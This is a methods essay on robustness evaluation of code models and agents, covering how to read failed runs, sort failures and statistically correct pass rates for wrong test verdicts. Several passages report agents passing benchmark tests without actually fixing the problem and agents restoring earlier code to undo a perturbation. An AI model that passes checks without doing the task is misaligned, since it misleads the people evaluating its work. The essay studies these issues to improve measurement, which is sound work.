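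This behavior is easier to count than the other three because restoring old code usually takes a recognizable command. A script could search every log for such commands, and a person could check the matches. Removing those runs from the results could bias the comparison, because agents may be more likely to undo the rewriting when a task is hard, and there is no equivalent group to remove from the original runs. It's safer to keep every run in the main comparison and report separately how often agents undid the rewriting. Researchers could also hide the project's earlier commits in both conditions so the agent has nothing to restore.

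### How often does a pattern occur?

The 20 logs can't show how common each pattern is, because the researchers didn't choose the runs at random and don't report how many runs showed each one.

Even 20 random runs would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a pattern occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance that none of the 20 contains it is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the largest share that is still plausible at the 95 percent level, we set this chance to 0.05:

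p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A pattern that never appears in 20 randomly drawn runs could therefore still occur in up to 14 percent of the full set. Lowering this limit to 5 percent would take 59 runs without the pattern, and lowering it to 1 percent would take 299.

The same calculation applies to cases where only one of the 20 perturbed runs failed. An agent that succeeds in all 20 original runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent, so one failure in 20 perturbed runs would not be surprising. Reading the failed run might reveal an interesting mistake, but a difference of one failure is too small to link that mistake to the perturbation.

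### Would the run have failed anyway?

From the published pass rates, we can work out that about 1,590 of the 8,640 runs on original code failed, compared with about 1,770 of the 8,640 runs on rewritten code. If F₀ and F₁ are the numbers of failures in two equally large groups of runs, then

smallest share of perturbed failures caused by the perturbation = (F₁ − F₀) / F₁

The estimated share of failures caused by the rewriting is 180 / 1,770, or about 10 percent. The true share could be higher, because the rewriting may also have helped some runs that would otherwise have failed, offsetting some of the failures it caused. But as many as nine in ten of the failures available to read may have had nothing to do with the rewriting.

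The log of a failed run can contain rewritten code even when the rewriting didn't cause the failure, so it's easy for a reader to blame the rewriting by mistake. Suppose the agent opened a file with strange conditions, misunderstood the bug and submitted a bad patch. It might have opened the same file and made the same mistake on the original code.

Reading failed runs is most useful on tasks where the perturbation lowers the pass rate. If an agent passes all 20 original runs of a task but only 12 of the 20 perturbed ones, the perturbation probably caused most of the eight failures. If it passes 12 of 20 in both conditions, the counts are no evidence that the perturbation caused any failures.

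### Testing a suspected cause

For each of the four patterns, a reader can see something definite in the log, and an experiment could test whether it mattered:

| Pattern | What the log shows | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the perturbation | A command that restores earlier code | Hide the earlier commits and rerun |
| Searching the wrong place | Search results full of planted strings | Remove only the planted strings and rerun |
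| "Fixing" perturbed code | Edits unrelated to the bug | Take those edits out of the patch and repeat the tests |
| Blaming it for a failed test | The agent names the split string as the reason | Rejoin that string and rerun |

Testing for the third pattern doesn't require running the agent again. If the patch passes once the unrelated edits are removed, those edits caused the failure. This test doesn't show whether the agent would have made similar edits in the original code.

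The other tests need repeated runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time with the planted strings and 90 percent of the time without them. About 20 runs on each version would give an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. One successful rerun without the strings would be weak evidence, because the agent also succeeds half the time with them.

Researchers can save effort by restarting a run at the critical step. In the pytest case, they could restore the files and log to their state when the test failed, then let Kimi continue 20 times with the string split and 20 times with it rejoined. This would show whether the split string affected what Kimi did next.

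Mahmud and colleagues propose several broader experiments that they haven't run. One applies a single transformation at a time. Another leaves the files that need fixing untouched, so that any drop must come from the surrounding code. A third varies the share of eligible places that are rewritten from 10 to 90 percent, to see whether agents cope up to a certain point and then get worse.

Applying transformations one at a time and removing them one at a time can give different answers. If either of two decoys is enough to mislead an agent, removing one doesn't help, because the other still misleads it, but applying each alone shows the effect of both. If an agent fails only when two transformations occur together, it succeeds when either is applied alone, so only removing one from the pair shows that it contributes to the failure.

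### Comparing with failures on the original code

An easier check is to see whether the same kind of failure occurs without the perturbation. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, gave two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, 25 tasks from two Java projects. The agents worked on four forms of the code: the original, one with new names, one with new names and restructured control flow, and one with both of those changes and reordered methods. Each agent ran each task ten times on each form.

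In 78 runs, the resulting code didn't compile. The cause was a syntax error in 32 of them and a wrong name for a new class, method or variable in the other 46, although the agents had been told which names to use. Each form of the code, including the original, had between 18 and 21 of these compilation failures, though the thesis's table of percentages implies about 25 for the original. Someone who read only the runs on renamed code wouldn't see this and might well conclude that the renaming had confused the agents. The thesis doesn't break down the causes by form, so naming errors could still have become more common while syntax errors became rarer.

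Drăgoi found no significant change in average success, which moved by between −0.3 and +2.6 points, and concludes that agents are mostly robust in practice. Mahmud and colleagues found drops, but the two studies score runs differently. Mahmud and colleagues count a run as successful only if it passes all the required tests, while Drăgoi averages the share of tests passed. Most of the Java tasks have between 100 and 400 tests. If only five of 200 tests concern the requested change, an agent that leaves the bug in place can still score 97.5 percent. The average share can therefore stay almost the same even if agents fail the actual task more often.

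One statistical test ranked Claude Code's results on the most heavily altered code above its results on the original. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code makes the agent read more instead of relying on what it remembers. The agent did read 15.7 percent more lines, but only 13 tasks had usable records and the result was barely significant. Among runs that compiled, the average scores differed by only 0.16 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from fewer compilation failures. Reading the runs that failed to compile would be a good way to test the explanation.

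The thesis also suggests that agents are more robust than models working without tools because they can run code and correct their mistakes. It cites a study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which models had to predict what a program returns. After edits such as renaming variables or swapping branches, accuracy fell by up to 70 percent for Gemini 3 and 68 percent for GPT-5.2. But predicting a program's result is very different from repairing a repository. To show that tools explain the robustness, researchers would need to give the same model the same tasks with and without the ability to run code.

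### Passing by ignoring the new task

Reading outputs can also show that a pass rate measured the wrong thing. Roh and colleagues reworded programming problems, and one of their changes reversed each problem's goal, for instance from finding a maximum to finding a minimum, but the tests often stayed the same. On a problem about counting elderly passengers, Qwen2.5-Coder passed by solving the original problem, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini models solved the reversed problem and failed.

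Roh and colleagues recognize that these pass rates don't reflect the models' ability to handle a reversed goal, yet they conclude that the experiment shows the models can't reverse a goal. Their reading of the failed runs undermines that conclusion, because some of the failures were correct answers to the new question.

The paper also reports 11 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a problem only after a supposedly distracting constraint was added, and suggests that the constraint made hidden assumptions explicit. But Gemini had solved 95 of the 100 original problems, so at most five could have changed from fail to pass in a single comparison. The 11 cases may include additional runs, in which case some of the changes could be due to chance.

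Another explanation is missing code comments. When the researchers turned the problems into games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 40 points according to their main table. They read its programs and noticed that it usually wrote comments for the original problems but not for the games. In their example, each passenger's record is a line of text with the age in a fixed position. The commented program reads the age correctly, while the uncommented one starts reading one character too late.

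Roh and colleagues suggest that writing comments helps the model reason. That may be true, but something else in the new prompt could also have caused both the missing comments and the mistake. The researchers could test this by asking the model to comment its code for the games and forbidding comments on the original problems. If comments help, the pass rate should rise on the games and fall on the original problems.

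### Measuring features of every failure

Measuring the same features in every output avoids the problem of a small sample. Rabbi and colleagues took tasks that a model had solved with the original prompt and calculated 18 features, such as how much the prompt had changed and how long the new program was. They then compared the outputs that failed after the perturbation with all the outputs:

impact = failure rate × (average among failures − overall average) / standard deviation

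An impact of zero means the failures have the same average as the whole group. The larger values reported for Java are around 0.10 to 0.15. If half of the outputs fail, an impact of 0.15 means the average among failures is 0.3 standard deviations above the overall average, a modest difference. Multiplying by the failure rate also makes languages harder to compare, because the same difference gets a higher score in a language where more outputs fail.

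One high-impact feature is how much the new program differs from the one written for the original prompt, but this does little to explain why programs fail. The original program was correct, so a program that fails must differ from it, while one that passes may be identical. A useful explanation needs features that exist before the model writes its answer, such as which words in the prompt changed.

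Keeping only tasks that a model has already solved causes the same selection problem as in De Koning and colleagues' study of memorization, so some of the failures that Rabbi and colleagues analyze would probably have occurred without any perturbation.

### Sorting failures into categories

To compare failures across many runs, researchers need categories that different people apply in the same way. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) presents an early set for model-written code. It has 60 question templates, each filled in with 100 sets of values. In one template, for example, the task is to sum the even numbers between two positions in a list, and the positions vary. Changing the values changes the task, so it isn't a meaning-preserving perturbation, but questions from the same template should be about equally hard.

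Automatic checks sorted 300,000 answers from five models into passes and nine kinds of failure. Some of these kinds are combined here, for the smaller Code Llama model and GPT-4 at their default settings:

| Result | Code Llama 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24.8% | 82.2% |
| No function, wrong name or wrong number of arguments | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Syntax or type error | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| Used too much time or memory | 0.6% | 0.9% |
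| Crashed while running | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Ran but gave a wrong result | 41.3% | 15.6% |

Wrong results make up 55 percent of Code Llama's failures and 87 percent of GPT-4's. As models make fewer obvious errors, automatic categories explain less, and people have to read more of the failures to find out what happened.

Honarvar and colleagues found five main causes of wrong results: using the wrong range, adding code that spoils a correct solution, doing steps in the wrong order, misunderstanding the question, and overlooking certain inputs. One program had to find the second-largest number in part of a list. It sorted the whole list before selecting the part, so it selected the wrong numbers.

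Honarvar and colleagues illustrate these causes but don't give counts or say how well two readers would agree on the cause of a failure. Some cases fit more than one category. One program for finding prime factors leaves out 2 because it checks whether a number is greater than 2 rather than at least 2. They count this as a missed input, but another reader could reasonably call it a wrong range.

The study also separates "consistent" from "random" failures by asking every question five times. A template counts as a consistent failure if the model answers at least one question correctly but gets some other question wrong all five times. Honarvar and colleagues see this as a sign of a gap in the model's reasoning. Chance can produce the same result, though. If a model has a 50 percent chance on every question, the probability of five wrong answers to a particular question is 1/32. With 100 questions,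 the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the model has an 80 percent chance on every question, the figure is only about 3 percent. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so five wrong answers are hardly stronger evidence than one.

Clear rules can prevent much of the overlap between categories. To develop them, two people could read the same small set of failures from both the original and perturbed conditions and note what they see. From these notes, they write a definition and an example for each category, and rules for borderline cases. They then sort a new set of failures independently and calculate Cohen's kappa before discussing their disagreements. If they revise the rules afterwards, they need another new set to measure agreement again.

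It also helps to look at which categories the readers confuse. Suppose they sort 60 failures and disagree on 12, nine of them between "wrong range" and "missed input". Merging these two categories would raise their agreement from 80 to 95 percent. If the distinction matters, they could keep both and agree to count every wrong boundary as a wrong range.

Failure categories should separate what an agent did from why it did it. Two readers can check in a log whether an agent edited a file unrelated to the bug. The claim that a planted string confused the agent is an explanation, so readers should record it separately, with the evidence. A run may need several labels, since an agent can search the wrong place and later misread a failed test.

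Researchers should report each failure category as a share of all runs, for both the original and perturbed tasks, because its share of failures can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 original runs fail, 5 of them because the agent edits the wrong file. After a perturbation, 20 of 100 runs fail, 8 of them for the same reason. Wrong-file failures fell from 50 to 40 percent of failures but rose from 5 to 8 percent of all runs.

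## Using a hand-checked sample to correct the pass rate

Researchers can check a random sample of outputs by hand and use the results to correct the pass rate for the full set. This matters for robustness because wrong test verdicts can make a real drop in performance look smaller, hide it, or show a drop where none exists.

### How wrong verdicts distort the drop

Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, s the chance that the tests accept a correct output, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. Perfect tests have s = 1 and f = 0. An output that passes is either correct and accepted or wrong and accepted, so the pass rate is

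q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

If s and f are the same in both conditions, subtracting the perturbed pass rate from the original one removes the first f and leaves

measured drop = (s − f) × true drop

When error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured drop is therefore smaller than the true one. In Datacurve's check of SWE-bench Pro, the tests rejected 24 percent of correct patches and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones, so s − f is about 0.68 and a true drop of 10 points would be measured as 6.8 points. Static analyzers shrink the drop far more. In the rebuilt tables for the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, Semgrep raised no alarm on 68 percent of the secure programs and 46 percent of the insecure ones. If those rates held in both conditions, a 10-point fall in the share of secure code would be measured as a fall of about two points.

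Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose 60 percent of the outputs are correct in both conditions and the tests never accept wrong code (f = 0). They accept 98 percent of correct outputs for the original prompts but only 90 percent for the perturbed ones, perhaps because the new wording leads the model to choose a different, equally valid error message. The pass rates are

0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 and 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.540

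which gives an apparent drop of 4.8 points although the model did equally well. Errors in the other direction can hide a drop. If the tests accept 90 percent of correct outputs on the originals and 98 percent on the perturbed prompts, a true fall from 60 to 55 percent changes the pass rate by only a tenth of a point.

Flips are also sensitive to wrong verdicts. Yanagawa and Gladen (1984) pointed out in *Estimating disease rates from a diagnostic test* that giving people the same imperfect test twice can badly misstate how many fell ill or recovered in between, even if the test is rarely wrong. If no task's true result changes but the tests give the wrong verdict on 5 percent of outputs at random, 9.5 percent of tasks will flip (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). The figure should be lower for code, since the same program normally gets the same verdict twice.

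### Why both verdicts need reading

People who want to know what went wrong naturally read the failures. If they read only those, they can find false fails but not false passes, so their corrections can only raise the pass rate.

Reading only the passes has the opposite effect and lowers the pass rate. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit 4,487 agent runs that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. One model wrote new tests for requirements in the task description that a patch might violate, and kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second model removed tests that demanded something the description didn't ask for. The remaining tests refuted 1,545 of the runs, or 34.4 percent. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate over all 8,862 runs from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

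That is strong evidence of false passes, but 33.2 percent doesn't estimate the share of correct runs, because nobody looked for correct patches among the 4,375 failures. If a tenth of those were correct, the share would be about 38 percent. The number of false passes found also depends on how thorough the search is. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a study in which agents could pass without fixing the problem on only 5.3 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. That study strengthened each task's tests once, while Yao and colleagues looked for faults in each patch.

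Medicine has the same problem. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that doctors usually give confirmatory tests only to people who tested positive. These tests show how many of the positive results were false, but not how many sick people the first test missed.

### Sampling passes and failures separately

If reviewers read a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures, the correct share is

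p = q × P(correct | pass) + (1 − q) × P(correct | fail)

where P(correct | pass) is the share of passing outputs that are correct. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. Suppose 70 percent of a model's outputs pass, and reviewers read 50 passes and 50 failures. They judge 45 of the passes and five of the failures correct:

p = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The pass rate was four points too high. If the study has enough outputs that q itself is precise, the standard error comes almost entirely from the two samples:

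√(0.70² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.30² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.032

Using the test verdicts makes the estimate more precise. Drawing and judging 100 outputs without them would give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. But a robustness drop is the difference between two corrected pass rates, so its standard error is about 4.6 points and its 95 percent margin of error is about nine points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point drop would require reading about 1,300 outputs.

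### Pairing tasks and sampling flips

Reviewers can get much more from the same effort by judging both outputs for each task they sample. Some tasks are hard in any wording, and pairing removes this source of variation, just as it does in McNemar's test. The tests sort the tasks into four groups, and the researchers sample from each. Here is an example with 100 tasks, or 200 outputs:

| Original, perturbed | Share of all tasks | Tasks read | What the reviewers find |
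|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 65% | 50 | One loss, one gain |
| Pass, fail | 10% | 20 | 16 losses, four unchanged |
| Fail, pass | 5% | 10 | Eight gains, two unchanged |
| Fail, fail | 20% | 20 | One loss, one gain |

A loss means the original output is correct and the perturbed one is wrong. In the first and last groups, losses and gains cancel. The estimated drop is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.80, or four points, compared with five from the tests. The standard error is about 2.6 points instead of 4.6. That is still too large to distinguish a four-point drop from zero, but detecting a five-point drop would now take about 410 readings instead of 1,300.

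Flips make up 15 percent of the tasks in this example but 30 percent of those read by hand. They are sampled more heavily because their true results vary most, and weighting each group by its share of all tasks keeps this from biasing the estimate. Tasks whose verdict stayed the same also need to be read. They account for about four-fifths of the remaining variance, because their groups are so large that a few hidden changes have a large effect on the estimate.

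Reviewers don't need to read a pair of identical programs if the task is unchanged, because both are right or both are wrong. When Mastropaolo and colleagues paraphrased method descriptions, Copilot wrote identical code for 484 of the 892 methods. Reviewers could have read all 38 flips and sampled the other 370 methods whose code differed.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for p gives another way to correct a score:

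p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) derives this formula for medical screening and shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Medical papers call s the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the estimator to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3 percent. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected rate. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

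With so few checks, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a model judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula also can't recover defects that a judge never reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, so there was no count to scale up. The same paper warns against mixing units, such as using an error rate measured per task to correct a score that counts runs.

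When a sample is drawn by verdict, the formula needs values of s and f that are weighted to match the shares of passes and failures among all outputs. In the earlier example, failures made up half of the sample but 30 percent of all outputs. Reviewers found 50 correct outputs, of which 45 had passed, and 50 wrong ones, of which five had passed. Unweighted, these counts give s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, so p = 0.75, which is further from 0.66 than the uncorrected 0.70. Weighting the sampled outputs gives s ≈ 0.95 and f ≈ 0.21, and the formula then returns 0.66.

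### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't use s and f. It treats a cheap verdict as a prediction of the expensive one, measures the average error on a small sample, and subtracts it:

corrected rate = pass rate − (share of false passes − share of false fails in the sample)

The part in brackets is called the rectifier. If reviewers read 100 outputs drawn at random from the full set and find seven false passes and three false fails, the rectifier is 0.04 and a pass rate of 0.70 becomes 0.66.

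The method requires the hand-checked sample to come from the same distribution as the remaining outputs, and the tests must not have been fitted to that sample. A team that repaired its tests while reading the sampled outputs would have to draw a new sample before correcting the pass rate. The quality of the tests doesn't affect the validity of the correction. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions, which here are the test verdicts, only make the method less efficient.

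Very poor predictions can make prediction-powered inference less precise than using the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a setting that controls how much weight the predictions get, which can be zero.

These methods use the same readings with different efficiency. For 100 outputs drawn at random, with the numbers above, each method estimates 0.66, but the standard errors differ:

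| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Hand readings alone | 4.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points |
| Stratified estimate | 3.0 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the three corrections rank in this order in large samples. Using only the hand readings has no fixed place in the ranking, because with a weak judge it can be more precise than Rogan–Gladen or prediction-powered inference. For binary verdicts, the best possible estimator uses P(correct | pass) and P(correct | fail), as the stratified estimate does, and a well-tuned version of PPI++ matches it. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with a model as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the hand-labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as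 the best ones. The judges were weak, which reduces Rogan–Gladen's precision most because it divides by s − f.

### Reusing error rates can reverse a result

Measuring the tests' errors once, on the original prompts, and using the results for every perturbation would save work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favor Rogan–Gladen for model judges because it allows this if only s and f stay the same. The other two corrections also require the share of correct outputs to stay the same, and a perturbation may well change that share.

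Suppose that on both the original and the perturbed prompts, 95 percent of correct programs pass the tests (s = 0.95) and 20 percent of incorrect ones do (f = 0.20). If the share of correct programs falls from 0.66 to 0.40 under perturbation, the pass rate falls from 0.695 to 0.50, a drop of 19.5 points when the true drop is 26. On the original prompts, 90 percent of the passes and 11 percent of the failures are correct. Applying those percentages to the perturbed pass rate gives a correct share of about 0.505. The estimated drop is then 15.5 points, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 19.5. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true share, (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.40.

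But a perturbation can also change s and f. In the example where the true share was 0.60 both times, dividing both pass rates by the original s of 0.98 increases the false drop from 4.8 points to 4.9. With a weaker judge, the division magnifies the error much more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example, comparing Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. The judge's s − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model gave a Rogan–Gladen interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

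The same arithmetic applies to original and perturbed inputs. Reviewers should therefore read outputs from both conditions, and the study should report s, f and s − f for each, with confidence intervals. Fiedler warns that sharing isn't proven safe even if the interval for the difference in s − f between conditions includes zero. A small mismatch can create a false difference when two scores are nearly tied.

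Other recent work includes the judge's error rates in the analysis. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them on a small hand-labelled set and uses them in a significance test that limits false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses them in a maximum-likelihood estimate and allows the judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs. Varying the accuracy by group could suit a study with several kinds of perturbation, but each group needs enough hand labels.

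### When the reviewers disagree

All of these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that reviewers either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. If they don't, the corrected score depends on who reviewed the programs. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, one of the two experts called 60 percent of the randomly chosen programs secure, while the other called only 34 percent of the same programs secure. Correcting a security score to match one expert or the other would give very different results, and reviewing more programs would not bring those results closer.

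Reviewers' errors distort the drop less than the score, provided the same people judge both conditions. The first equation applies to reviewers too, since each has their own s and f. If a reviewer accepts 95 percent of correct outputs and 10 percent of wrong ones in both conditions, a true drop of 10 points becomes 8.5. But a reviewer who is stricter with strange-looking code can still create a false drop. If there are two reviewers, researchers can calculate the drop separately from each one's verdicts. If the two drops are similar, the reviewers' difference in strictness matters little.

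Undetermined cases need similar treatment. If reviewers can't tell whether five of the 50 sampled passes in the first example are correct, the estimate is seven percentage points higher when all five are counted as correct than when all five are counted as wrong (0.70 × 5/50). The study should report both estimates.

### The order of work

The order of the steps matters because each one can bias the next.

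1. **Validate the perturbations.** People check whether the new prompts or programs keep the task, before any model runs on them. A task that fails the check leaves both conditions. If researchers make this decision after seeing the results, they may find more fault with the prompts that models failed.
2. **Run the tests on paired tasks.** Each task appears in its original and perturbed form, with the same tests. Extra runs on the originals show how many flips occur without a perturbation.
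3. **Draw a random sample from each verdict and condition.** With paired tasks, this means sampling from the four groups in the table above. The researchers record the size of each group, because they need it for the weights.
4. **Review blind.** Reviewers judge the outputs in a shuffled order by written criteria, without the condition or the test result. The form matters as well. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, it displayed the model judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls reviewers towards agreeing with it.
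5. **Correct the score.** The study reports the uncorrected and corrected drops side by side. The interval has to include the uncertainty from the hand-checked sample, and outputs for the same task are not independent, since one bad test can misjudge them all. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers along with the judge's error rates. A robustness study would resample whole tasks.
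6. **Choose striking cases for explanation.** Researchers can now pick whichever runs look most revealing, including ones outside the sample. These cases stay out of the calculation, and the study says how it chose them.

Tests written during the review can be useful if the researchers run them on outputs from both conditions. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of their audit that examines randomly chosen runs and applies the resulting tests to the other runs on the same task. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4 percent of the false passes that the full audit found, at 15.4 percent of the cost. In a robustness study, the examined runs should come equally from both conditions. Tests based only on perturbed outputs would be better at catching mistakes in those outputs, so f would no longer be equal across the two conditions.

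### Is the correction worth it?

Checking outputs by hand is slow. At 15 minutes per output, the 410 readings in the paired example would take more than 100 hours, and judging a patch to a large repository can take much longer. Combining people with an automatic judge reduces this work only to a limited extent. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) summarizes a result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, these methods can at best halve the number of human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on chatbot conversations and found that the Rogan–Gladen correction did not beat estimating the score directly from the same number of human labels for any of them. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the correction to beat direct estimation.

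A correction can also make an estimate worse. In the first example, the gain was modest, because the correction removed a bias of four points but added a standard error of about three. If the bias had been one point, the uncorrected pass rate would usually have been closer to the truth. Correcting the drop has the same risk, because equal errors may cause little bias while the correction adds a lot of noise. If the reviewers are careless, the correction replaces the tests' errors with their own.

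A narrow interval around an uncorrected score doesn't account for errors in the verdicts. In some of the cases tested by Chen, Lu and colleagues, 90 percent intervals based on the raw judge's scores missed the true value every time. If the interval is wide after correction, there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether the drop is real, and readers should know that. Reviewer error is a reason to use two reviewers and publish their verdicts rather than skip the hand check, which would leave the tests' errors unmeasured.

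Researchers who can't do a full correction can still check whether false fails could explain their result. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80 to 73.3 percent. If false fails caused the whole drop, at least 6.7 percent of all perturbed outputs, or a quarter of the perturbed failures, would have to be correct code that the tests rejected. If reviewers read 30 of those failures at random and find no correct code, the true share is probably below 10 percent, too low for false fails alone to explain the drop. Extra false passes on the original prompts could still explain it, so the reviewers would also need to read some of the passes on those prompts.
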